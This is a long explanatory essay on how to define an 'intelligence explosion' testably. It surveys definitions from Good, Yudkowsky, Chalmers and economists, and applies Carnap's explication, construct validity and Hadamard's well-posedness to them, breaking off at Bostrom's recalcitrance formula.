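# How to define an intelligence explosion so that it can be tested

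## What "intelligence explosion" has been taken to mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones, so that AI capability rises rapidly. The phrase goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Economists, philosophers, forecasters and AI companies have since used it, and related terms such as "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement", to mean quite different things, including a kind of machine, a kind of curve, a rate of economic growth, and a decade of research done in a year. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI progress and still disagree about whether an explosion is under way.

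### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines for the argument. In plain steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far outdoes every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

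The argument depends mostly on the inference from step 3 to step 4. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the missing part, in which the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Step 3 covers only the first round. Step 4 also requires the later rounds to succeed, by a large enough margin and in a short enough time, and Good gives no figure for either.

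Good's term "better" needs a measure, but he gives none. Sixty years later, as Ord notes, there is still no agreed conception of intelligence to measure.

Suppose there were one, and the first ultraintelligent machine scored 100 on it. If each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the tenth successor scores 259. If instead the first gain is 10 points and every later gain is half the one before, the scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and never reach 120. Every machine in both sequences designs a better one, as in step 3, but only the first sequence resembles an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Good's "unquestionably" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that the explosion may not follow if new ideas get harder to find or if the process runs short of an essential input.

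Whether repeated improvement counts as an explosion also depends on how long each round takes. Ten rounds fit inside a year if each lasts a month, but take half a century if each lasts five years. Few people would call the slower case an explosion, even with the 10% gains.

Good came closest to a definition three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage of the cost, one with that of a baby Newton. They would teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a cheaper and larger one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, and Good explains in an endnote that "explosive" means far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. This compares speeds, but it concerns science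 as a whole rather than the intelligence of machines, and Good doesn't put a number on "far".

### What AI progress consists of

Three inputs go into a modern AI model. The first is compute, meaning computing hardware and its use. Developers use it to train models, run trained models, and test research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

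The second input is algorithms, the methods by which a developer turns compute into a capable model. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. The training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

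The third is data, meaning the text, images and practice problems a model learns from. Data is hard to separate from the second, software. For example, filtering bad text out of the training set reduces the compute needed for a given result, so it counts as better software under Epoch AI's definition.

Researchers often multiply the amount of hardware by the efficiency of algorithms and call the product effective compute. Doubling the number of chips and halving the compute that algorithms need quadruples effective compute. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year.

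People produce these improvements through research and development, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides broadly into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still lagged well behind them at choosing goals. A feedback loop exists as soon as AI does some of this work, and its strength depends on how much sooner the next model arrives, or how much better it is, because of that help.

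### Linear, exponential and faster

"Rapidly escalating" can describe several curves. In the table below, each quantity starts at 1. The first gains one unit a year and the second doubles every year. The third doubles in the first year, grows fourfold in the second year, eightfold in the year after that, and so on.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
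| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 |

A single equation, which economists often use and which Ord takes as a starting point, covers the main cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. If p = 0, A rises by the same amount every year, which is linear growth. If p = 1, the rise is proportional to A, so the percentage rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, the percentage rate climbs, and in this equation A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is singular growth. The third column of the table shows a milder case, in which the percentage rate rises without limit but A is still finite in every year.

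All three columns of the table agree at the end of year 1, so one good year is poor evidence about the shape of growth. The shape also depends on the units. If we count doublings instead of units, the exponential column becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is a straight line, and the third column becomes 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, which is slower than exponential. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. An Elo rating is in essence the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Good did not specify a scale, and a test of his claim needs one because the choice can change the shape of the growth.

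### Five families of definition

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of the intelligence explosion and related concepts from 28 publications, the first by Good and the latest from June 2026. Tom Cunningham is an economist at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the lead author of the economics paper above. Most of the terms in the collection have been used only by their inventors. Cunningham lists the terms by date, but most fall into five families when sorted by what would have to happen for each term to apply.

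The first definition uses the return on reinvested intelligence as its test. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an explosion as occurring when cognitive work spent on improving cognition yields far more than it used, soon enough to be reinvested in the next round. Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, compares this to the multiplication factor of a nuclear chain reaction. The process dies out if the factor is well below one, grows slowly if it is slightly above one, and explodes if it is far above one. The philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems, also fits this definition.

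The second family of definitions concerns who does the work. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead requires that the gains continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next. Whitfill and Cunningham found people using the term much more loosely, for any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement, and stopped using it in a technical sense for that reason.

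A third group of writers defines an intelligence explosion only by the shape of the curve of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the shortest definition, that AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time". Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a weaker one, defining a software intelligence explosion as accelerating AI progress from software alone, with the stock of hardware held constant.

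Economists have tended to set a threshold in output. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Cunningham quotes, dates the "Singularity" to the time when economic growth crosses 20% a year. Yudkowsky explicitly separates the intelligence explosion thesis from any general speed-up of the economy, so there is no agreement that the first and fourth families measure the same thing.

The fifth family of definitions counts years of progress. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe a software intelligence explosion as multiple years of AI progress compressed into a single year through software advances alone. Davidson and Houlden define a year of progress as the recent annual gain from compute and software together, or about a tenfold rise in effective compute. Forethought uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean accelerating progress,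 which is a different condition. Progress can keep accelerating without ever fitting two years' worth into one, and a fast but steady pace can fit in five.

Several entries in the survey, such as "superhuman coder", don't fit any family exactly, because they name a level of skill and not a process. They are closest to the second family, as stages on the way to a closed loop. The Singularity, which the novelist Vernor Vinge described in 1993 as the point where "our old models must be discarded", doesn't fit any family, and it is hard to see how anyone would date it.

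### One laboratory and five verdicts

Suppose a laboratory's effective compute has grown tenfold a year for some time. The laboratory then hands its experiments over to AI agents, while people still choose the research directions. Progress doubles in speed, so effective compute now grows a hundredfold a year, and all of the extra growth comes from better software. After that, each new model is much better than the last, but none makes the research go any faster. The world economy grows by 3% a year throughout.

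Has there been an intelligence explosion?

Under the growth-curve definitions, the laboratory is not undergoing an intelligence explosion. It moved from one exponential to a steeper one, so its growth rate rose once and then stopped rising, and nothing is on course to become infinite in a finite time.

This case is not an intelligence explosion on the returns definition either, since reinvestment increased research speed once and then stopped adding to it. It is less clear whether Yudkowsky would call the result a fizzle or a slow burn, because that depends on what one takes as the return. Research speed has levelled off, which looks like a fizzle, but capability is still compounding, which looks like a slow burn.

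The laboratory doesn't meet Anthropic's closed-loop condition, because people still choose the research directions. If the agents took over that job and the pace stayed the same, the condition would be met without any change in measured progress. Under the loosest usage, which counts any feedback at all, the laboratory qualified on the day the agents started to help.

The economic verdict is no, because 3% is not 20%. Nothing inside the laboratory bears on it.

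The laboratory could well meet the remaining definition, compression, because it makes two years of progress in every calendar year, and two is "multiple". A strict reader would exclude the progress that came from new chips, since Ho and Whitfill count only software, and that brings the figure below two. Someone who required three years of progress in one would say no in either case. The answer depends on a number that the short definition doesn't specify.

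The two definitions disagree even when the case isn't marginal. If the speed-up were tenfold instead of double, the case would clearly count as an intelligence explosion under the compression definition, but it still wouldn't under the growth-curve definition. Ord ends with almost this example, in which each year brings a decade of human-only progress but the fundamental shape of the curve doesn't change, and thinks it would bring many of the same dangers.

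Good did make dated predictions. In his 1962 essay he guessed 1978, and in his 1965 paper he rated an ultraintelligent machine, with an explosion to follow, as more probable than not within the twentieth century. Those predictions failed because nobody had built the machine, so they didn't test his claim about what such a machine would set off. If an ultraintelligent machine existed today and took three years to design a slightly better one, critics could call the argument refuted, defenders could ask for more time, and nothing in the 1965 paper would settle the dispute. We should therefore ask whether each family yields predictions that could fail, and what someone would have to observe, on what scale and by what date, before its supporters had to admit that the explosion hadn't come.

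## Standards for a well-posed and testable concept

Astronomers faced a dispute of this kind when they found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto and with a fairly similar orbit. They could not say whether it was a tenth planet, and more observation would not have helped, because "planet" had no accepted definition. They replaced the old concept with a more exact one, which excluded both Eris and Pluto (Pinder 2018, *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*).

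A definition of the intelligence explosion should be exact and refer only to things that someone can measure. A small measurement error shouldn't change whether something counts as an intelligence explosion.

### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1950) named the astronomers' method "explication" in *O explikaci*, the Czech version of the opening chapter of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Explication replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. Here the explicandum is Good's informal idea, and each of the five families supplies candidates for the explicatum. Carnap held that, because the explicandum is vague, nobody can prove an explication right or wrong. We can only ask whether it is satisfactory and whether it is better than its rivals.

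Before defining a vague concept, we have to make it clear enough for practical purposes. Carnap complained that philosophers ask "What is causality?" or "What is life?" and start answering without checking that everyone means roughly the same thing. By his test, a term is clear enough if a listener can predict how the speaker would apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. A speaker might explain, for example, that by "salt" she means the stuff in the kitchen and not the chemist's much wider class. This explanation only clarifies the kitchen word, and the explication comes when she replaces it with "sodium chloride".

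"Intelligence explosion" passes Carnap's test at the extremes. Most people would apply the term to machines that redesigned themselves and went from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within a month, and hardly anyone would apply it to a firm that improved its spam filter by buying more chips. People disagree about the cases in between, such as the laboratory with five verdicts.

Carnap then sets four requirements for the new concept, the explicatum. It must be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It must have exact rules of use. It must be fruitful, which for an empirical concept means that scientists can use it to state many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other requirements allow.

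Carnap's example of fish shows how far he would let a new concept depart from the everyday one it replaces. In everyday speech, "fish" used to mean roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap calls "piscis" and which covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills. In his view, they changed a rule of language rather than discovering that people had been wrong about whales, and they could have chosen an equally exact concept that included whales. They preferred the narrower one because many more general statements are true of everything in piscis than of all animals that live in water.

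"Warm" sorts things into groups, "warmer than" orders them, and temperature gives each a number. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers give an exact rule for measuring it, and, as Pinder notes, temperature appears in laws such as the ideal gas law. Carnap thought that psychologists and social scientists too often overlooked comparisons like "warmer than", assuming that without a number they could only sort things into kinds. Similarly, we might be able to establish that AI contributed more to AI research this year than last, long before anyone agreed on a scale or on the point at which an explosion begins.

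Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, argues that we should judge an explicatum by its role in a particular theory, and that the old concept of fish is still good for fishmongers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains that one concept can also have several explications at once. Its main example is Carnap's work on confirmation. A scientist who calls a hypothesis "confirmed" by an experiment may mean that the hypothesis is now probably true, or only that the experiment made it more probable. Evidence that raises a hypothesis from 1% to 10% confirms it only in the second sense. Mixing the two senses lets one derive the absurd result that every statement confirms every other, and separating them removes the paradox.

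"Intelligence explosion" can similarly mean either progress that is very fast or progress that is getting faster. It may be better to define both concepts exactly than to argue over which one the phrase should refer to.

### Whether exactness changes the subject

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject instead of solving philosophical problems. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

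Pinder develops one of Strawson's examples, in which a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. There seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, yet the plate can't be both warm and cold, so it seems to be neither. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, since a thermometer reading doesn't depend on anyone's sensations. But a person who was puzzled about warmth still doesn't know which step of the original argument was mistaken, or why it looked sound.

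Schroeder and Preston (2019) point out in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* that Strawson did not object to exact concepts for use in science. His complaint was about concepts that are used outside science.

Carnap replied that natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for others. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses her of evading the problem of using a pocketknife correctly. The philosopher Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends explication, thought this analogy missed the point because the bacteriologist never had a question about the pocketknife, while Strawson's puzzled philosopher has one about the everyday concept.

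So how much the objection matters depends on what someone wants to know. The astronomers wanted a principled way to classify bodies in space, and they lost nothing by dropping the old concept. Similarly, most people who ask whether an intelligence explosion is coming want to know what machines will do and how soon, and they don't much care how the phrase is used in English.

Strawson's worry still applies to some of the candidates. If a new source of cheap energy pushed economic growth past 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a Singularity would be met even though no machine had designed anything. The threshold is precise, but it measures something other than what Good asked about.

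Theorems about exact concepts raise a related problem. Maher suggested that a result about an exact concept gives us reason to believe the same thing about the vague concept it resembles. Schroeder and Preston object that if the two concepts differ a lot, the proof may depend on the very features that the vague one lacks, and if they hardly differ, we gain nothing by using the exact one.

The first half of the dilemma is a serious warning about growth models. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, it is A that grows to infinity, and this applies to real machines only to the extent that they have some property that behaves like A. The second half seems too strong, because trying to write Good's argument as an equation immediately shows that it lacks a scale, which is worth knowing even if it changes nobody's mind about the clear cases.

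### Measuring what nobody can observe directly

An exact definition may still refer to something that nobody can observe. For example, researchers have to infer a model's capability from its answers to questions. Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to deal with it. Cronbach and Meehl call the unobserved attribute a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures that construct.

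Cronbach and Meehl argue that to make clear what a construct is, we have to state the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a nomological network. Its laws connect constructs with one another, constructs with observations, and observations with other observations. A construct has a place in science only if at least some laws in its network involve things we can observe.

Their example is a test, X, that someone puts forward as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Scores on X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Anxiety would explain this, but so would academic ambition. The investigator therefore looks at what else goes with X:

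- fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45)
- loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks (0.55)
- scores on an established anxiety scale (0.68)
- social class, vocational aim and values (almost no correlation)

The last result matters as much as the others because a test of ambition should correlate with at least some of those things. The lack of any such correlation makes the rival explanation unlikely.

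Cronbach and Meehl wanted conclusions about a test's validity to be a matter of degree. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of 0.40 is 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, the square, 0.36, gives a tentative lower limit for creativity's share. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. Reporting this wide range is more honest than declaring that the test "is valid".

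People first had reason to trust the thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with their sense of touch. The readings then proved more regular than touch. Different observers got the same number, samples of one material melted at nearly the same temperature, and the pressure of a gas rose almost in a straight line with the reading. Eventually the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat. Now, if a thermometer reading conflicts with how warm something feels, we trust the reading. A measure of AI progress could likewise start from experts' impressions and eventually be trusted over them, but only after it had shown similar regularities.

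None of this settles a dispute between people who accept different networks. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. An economist may think that an intelligence explosion must raise national output within a year, while a computer scientist thinks it could stay inside a few laboratories for much longer. Flat output figures would count against an intelligence explosion as the economist understands it, but not as the computer scientist does.

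Messick (1995) is the usual reference for two ways a measure can fail. The measure can leave out part of the construct, or it can include something that isn't part of it. A test of AI research skill that contained only well-specified experiments would leave out the choice of goals, where Anthropic's models lagged. If the test's answers had leaked into the training data, scores would rise without any rise in skill. Either fault could make progress look explosive when it wasn't, because the test would omit the slowest part of the work or count gains that never happened.

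Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A correlation is not enough, however high it is. For example, the electricity use of an AI company's data centres may rise with the capability of its models because both rise with investment in hardware. But a better algorithm could make the models more capable on the same machines without changing electricity use. Electricity use would therefore be a poor measure of capability, particularly when testing for a software intelligence explosion, in which capability rises through better algorithms rather than more hardware.

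The condition that the attribute must exist is harder to meet. If nothing corresponds to a single quantity called "intelligence", then no test of it is valid, and a claim that it is exploding refers to nothing. Cronbach and Meehl are more tolerant, since they allow a new construct to start with a loose meaning that becomes more precise as researchers find further laws. A researcher could avoid the problem by choosing something narrower, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a fixed test. That quantity certainly exists, but it is quite different from what Good was writing about.

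### Mathematics benchmarks as a test case

Researchers have started to apply these standards to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions and tasks used to score AI models, but progress has been patchy. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes attention to construct validity in AI evaluation as limited. A claim that AI is speeding up AI research is a productivity claim, and the paper cites work by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them.

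Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, give one reason for such failures. They distinguish four levels: the background concept with all its loose meanings, a systematized concept, the measuring instruments, and the individual measurements. They observe that people in machine learning tend to go straight from the background concept to the instruments. The step they skip, systematizing the concept, is close to what Carnap called explication.

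*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes mathematical reasoning as an example. Many benchmarks aim to measure it, including MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench. If they do measure the same ability, models with high scores on one should tend to have high scores on the others, which psychologists call convergent validity. The correlations should also be weaker with tests of other abilities, which they call discriminant validity. The simplest mathematical model of this treats each score as the sum of a shared part and an error:

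score on benchmark i = aᵢ × ability + errorᵢ

Here aᵢ is how strongly benchmark i is connected to the hidden ability. If scores and ability are in standard units and the errors are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their values of a. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation should be 0.72. If the measured correlation is 0.2, the benchmarks cannot both be measuring the ability as well as we supposed.

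Benchmarks can agree with each other without fully covering the ability they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists content validity as a separate requirement, meaning that the tasks must represent every important aspect of that ability. AIME problems all have whole-number answers, so a model could do very well on them without being able to write a proof.

Discriminant validity is probably the harder of the two correlational standards to meet with AI. If developers train each new model with more compute and better methods than the last, it will tend to beat its predecessor at mathematics, translation and law at once. Scores on a mathematics benchmark and a law exam will then correlate highly over time, just as scores on two mathematics benchmarks will. For the same reason, a dozen benchmark curves that all turn upwards together may not be independent evidence, because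 they may all reflect one cause, such as a rise in spending.

### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. Mathematicians apply these conditions mostly to equations, but we can also apply them to a definition by treating the facts about AI progress as the data and the verdict, explosion or no explosion, as the solution.

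Good's account gives no scale or time limit, so it fails the first condition for many possible histories. A definition that requires "multiple" years of progress in one year fails the second condition, since readers can take "multiple" to mean two or three.

Uniqueness is also a problem when researchers try to infer a curve's causes. Suppose hardware has been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.5-fold, so effective compute has been growing tenfold. The next year, effective compute grows twentyfold. Hardware might have grown eightfold or algorithmic efficiency fivefold, while the other factor grew at its usual rate, and countless other combinations would give the same total. Only growth in algorithmic efficiency could be part of a software intelligence explosion, and the total doesn't show how much of it there was. Even separate figures for hardware and algorithms wouldn't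 show whether AI or a larger human staff had produced the better algorithms.

The third condition is hard to meet for any concept with a sharp threshold, because a yes-or-no verdict can't change by a small amount. Suppose a definition requires three years of progress in one year, and researchers estimate 2.9 with a standard error of 0.3. The estimate is informative, but reducing it to "no" hides the roughly 37% chance that the true figure is above three, assuming the errors follow a bell curve and we know nothing else. Revising the estimate up by 0.2, which is less than the standard error, would change the verdict from "no explosion" to "explosion" even though almost nothing about the world had changed.

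Some thresholds do mark a real difference, such as the multiplication factor of one in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Start with one unit of activity and compare factors of 0.99 and 1.01:

| Rounds | Factor 0.99 | Factor 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | about 21,000 |

The two processes have opposite long-run outcomes, but after ten rounds they still look much alike. An observer who knew the factor only to within 2% could not tell which long-run outcome to expect, but could forecast round ten reasonably well, because the result after a small fixed number of rounds changes only modestly with the factor. It is therefore safer to ask how much AI will have improved by a stated date than whether the improvement will continue forever.

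Researchers can limit the effect of measurement error near a threshold by publishing the estimate and its margin of error along with the verdict. They can also leave a range undecided, for example by counting more than 3.5 years of progress as an explosion and less than 2.5 as none. This creates two boundaries instead of one, but a small error near either no longer turns a yes into a no.

### Six questions for any definition

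These standards give us six questions to ask of each candidate.

1. What quantity, on what scale? A definition has to name the thing that grows and the units in which we count it. "Capability" is not yet an answer, and neither is a benchmark score unless there is evidence that the benchmark measures what people take it to measure.

2. What pattern counts? It might be growth that keeps getting faster, a speed above some threshold, or a loop with no people in it. The definition also needs a period over which the pattern has to appear.

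3. Does the verdict survive a change of scale? If the temperature goes from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number doubles, but in Fahrenheit it goes only from 50 to 68. "Warmer" is true on both scales and "twice as warm" is not. A definition that depends on the shape of a curve needs a reason for using one scale and not another, such as a law that takes its simplest form there.

4. Can finite, noisy data decide it? Nobody will ever observe an infinite quantity, and few measurements of AI progress are accurate to 1%. We need to know how many years of data, with how large an error, would be enough to separate an explosion from ordinary growth.

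5. Can an observer tell rival causes apart? Good's explosion comes from machines that improve machines. More money, more chips and more human researchers can all speed up progress as well, so a rising curve is weak evidence until someone has estimated what would have happened without the help of AI.

6. Does it keep the point of Good's idea? A definition may give up some familiar cases, as the zoologists gave up whales. But it should still pick out a process in which machines take over the work of improving machines and soon leave people far behind. It is easier to do well on the first four questions by choosing something convenient to measure, and the price of that convenience usually appears here.

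## Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The returns family is the closest of the five to Good's argument. Its test is whether each round of improvement yields enough new cognition to make the next round larger. The investment can go into running more computers, building faster ones or finding better algorithms.

### Fermi's reactor and three scenarios

Yudkowsky bases his chain-reaction comparison on the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in which Enrico Fermi's team started a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Its multiplication factor, k, was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. At a k of 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Most neutrons come straight from splitting atoms, but about 0.6% come later, when fragments of those atoms break down. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction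 would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

How soon a return arrives matters as much as how large it is. An AI that rewrites its own software can reinvest the gains much sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky uses k to label three scenarios, though he doesn't offer the reactor as evidence about AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", exponentially more work yields only linear gains, because the easy discoveries run out. For example, if the return is the base-10 logarithm of the work, 1,000 units of work return 3, and adding those 3 to the 1,000 raises the return only to 3.001. In the "intelligence combustion", AIs join a world economy that has long grown roughly exponentially, and growth speeds up gradually as they take on more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view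 to the economist Robin Hanson. He himself expects the third scenario, the intelligence explosion. He points out that human inventors could never reinvest their gains in larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms, whereas an AI could.

### Evidence from evolution, chess and chips

Yudkowsky collects cases in which somebody, or natural selection, invested in better cognition or technology:

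| Case | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Chess hardware | Exponentially more computing power | Linear gains in Elo rating |
| Chess software | Programmers' work | About 500 Elo points more than Deep Blue, at a fifth of its computing speed |
| Computer chips | Exponentially growing research spending | Exponentially growing computing power, with a shorter doubling time |
| Human evolution | Natural selection over millions of years | Growing intelligence, with no clear sign of a slowdown |
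| Science | Exponentially growing effort | Arguably no more change in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970 |

Yudkowsky argues that all of these facts are true together, so they must describe returns on different kinds of investment. In his view, a good theory should account for every row, not just the one that suits one's position.

Yudkowsky gives most weight to evidence from evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra intelligence had been worth little when a mutation made the brain more efficient, natural selection would have favoured a smaller brain that did the same work for less energy. He infers that better mental algorithms made further investment in brains more worthwhile.

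One objection is that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which lets people build up knowledge over generations. A species gains that ability only once, so the gap between humans and chimpanzees may be weak evidence of what a still better brain would add. Yudkowsky concedes that growth records can hardly settle the question, but he doubts that a species as young as ours has already passed every important threshold.

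Evolution also differs from the loop that Good described, because no early human used its intelligence to design the next brain. The fossil record is therefore evidence about how hard it is to improve a brain from outside, and Yudkowsky needs a further step to apply it to an AI that improves itself. He reasons that if constant outside pressure produced steady gains, pressure that grew with each gain should produce accelerating ones. This is plausible if the problem AI designers face gets harder no faster than evolution's did, but he accepts that the two difficulty curves are almost certainly different.

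### Yudkowsky's plan for a test

Yudkowsky deliberately leaves "intelligence" loosely defined. He draws an analogy with early scientists asking why fire is hot. If they had defined fire as "the release of phlogiston", they would have built a wrong theory into the question, so it was wiser to point at the bright hot stuff coming off the sticks. In Carnap's terms, Yudkowsky clarifies the explicandum and puts off the explication. Elsewhere he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", but he thinks this definition corresponds poorly to anything in the historical record.

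He proposes three steps towards a testable theory. First, each side in the debate would write down its growth curves as functions from cumulative investment to output, and state which historical observations rule out which curves. Researchers would then put the rival curves into a common format. Finally, they would build a model broad enough to include the truth, favour simple curves over contrived ones, and update on the evidence.

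Hanson distrusted the hidden quantities in such a theory, like the "difficulty" of the next improvement. He preferred to extend measured trends, and to accept new abstractions only after they had proved useful on familiar problems. Yudkowsky replied that the measured trends came from a world in which human brains did all the research, so they could break once machines did it. Both objections seem right. A theory about difficulty makes no predictions until someone finds a way to measure difficulty, and a trend in chip speeds may not continue once machines design the chips.

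Even if the plan succeeded, Yudkowsky expected only a few rough yes-or-no answers. He thought good data was unlikely on some questions, including what the best warning sign of an imminent explosion would be.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument as premises that a critic could reject one at a time:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
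2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human, which he calls AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the other two. All three hold only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate effort to stop the process.

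Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so we should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to do it faster. For the second premise, he argues that we will probably create AI by a method that we can then improve. Machine learning is such a method because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, whereas simulating the same brain more accurately does not by itself produce a cleverer system.

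The third premise describes the explosion. Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, and argues that it can build a successor that exceeds it by at least as much, and so on. His argument depends on the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and each system is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 rounds are enough.

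Chalmers names three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Returns may diminish, so that each gain is only half the one before. Or a more intelligent system may not be a better designer.

In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers repeats a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. The parody defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone will believe this, even though it copies Good's wording almost exactly. Chalmers notes that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The form of Good's argument doesn't establish its conclusion, so its defenders also have to show that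 designing AI differs from teaching in this respect.

One of the commentators, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge to a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument requires every step to be at least as large as the first. That answers the formal objection, but the dispute then becomes whether such steps are possible. Chalmers admitted that his case may largely depend on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it.

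### An explosion without a measure of intelligence

Some people deny that intelligence is one thing we can measure. To answer them, Chalmers restates the argument with two specific abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it. The argument also requires that we can build a system with more G than we have. H is an ability we care about that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

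This is an improvement because researchers can test how well a model programs, let it help build a successor, and test the successor. They can also check whether H rises with G, which is not guaranteed. Chalmers thinks the capacity to do science is more likely to rise with G than the capacity to be happy.

But "proportionately" still needs a scale for intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the original argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. He therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions. We may judge by intuition that a physicist is cleverer than a mouse, but we can hardly judge that way whether she is ten times or a million times as clever.

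### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question as a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

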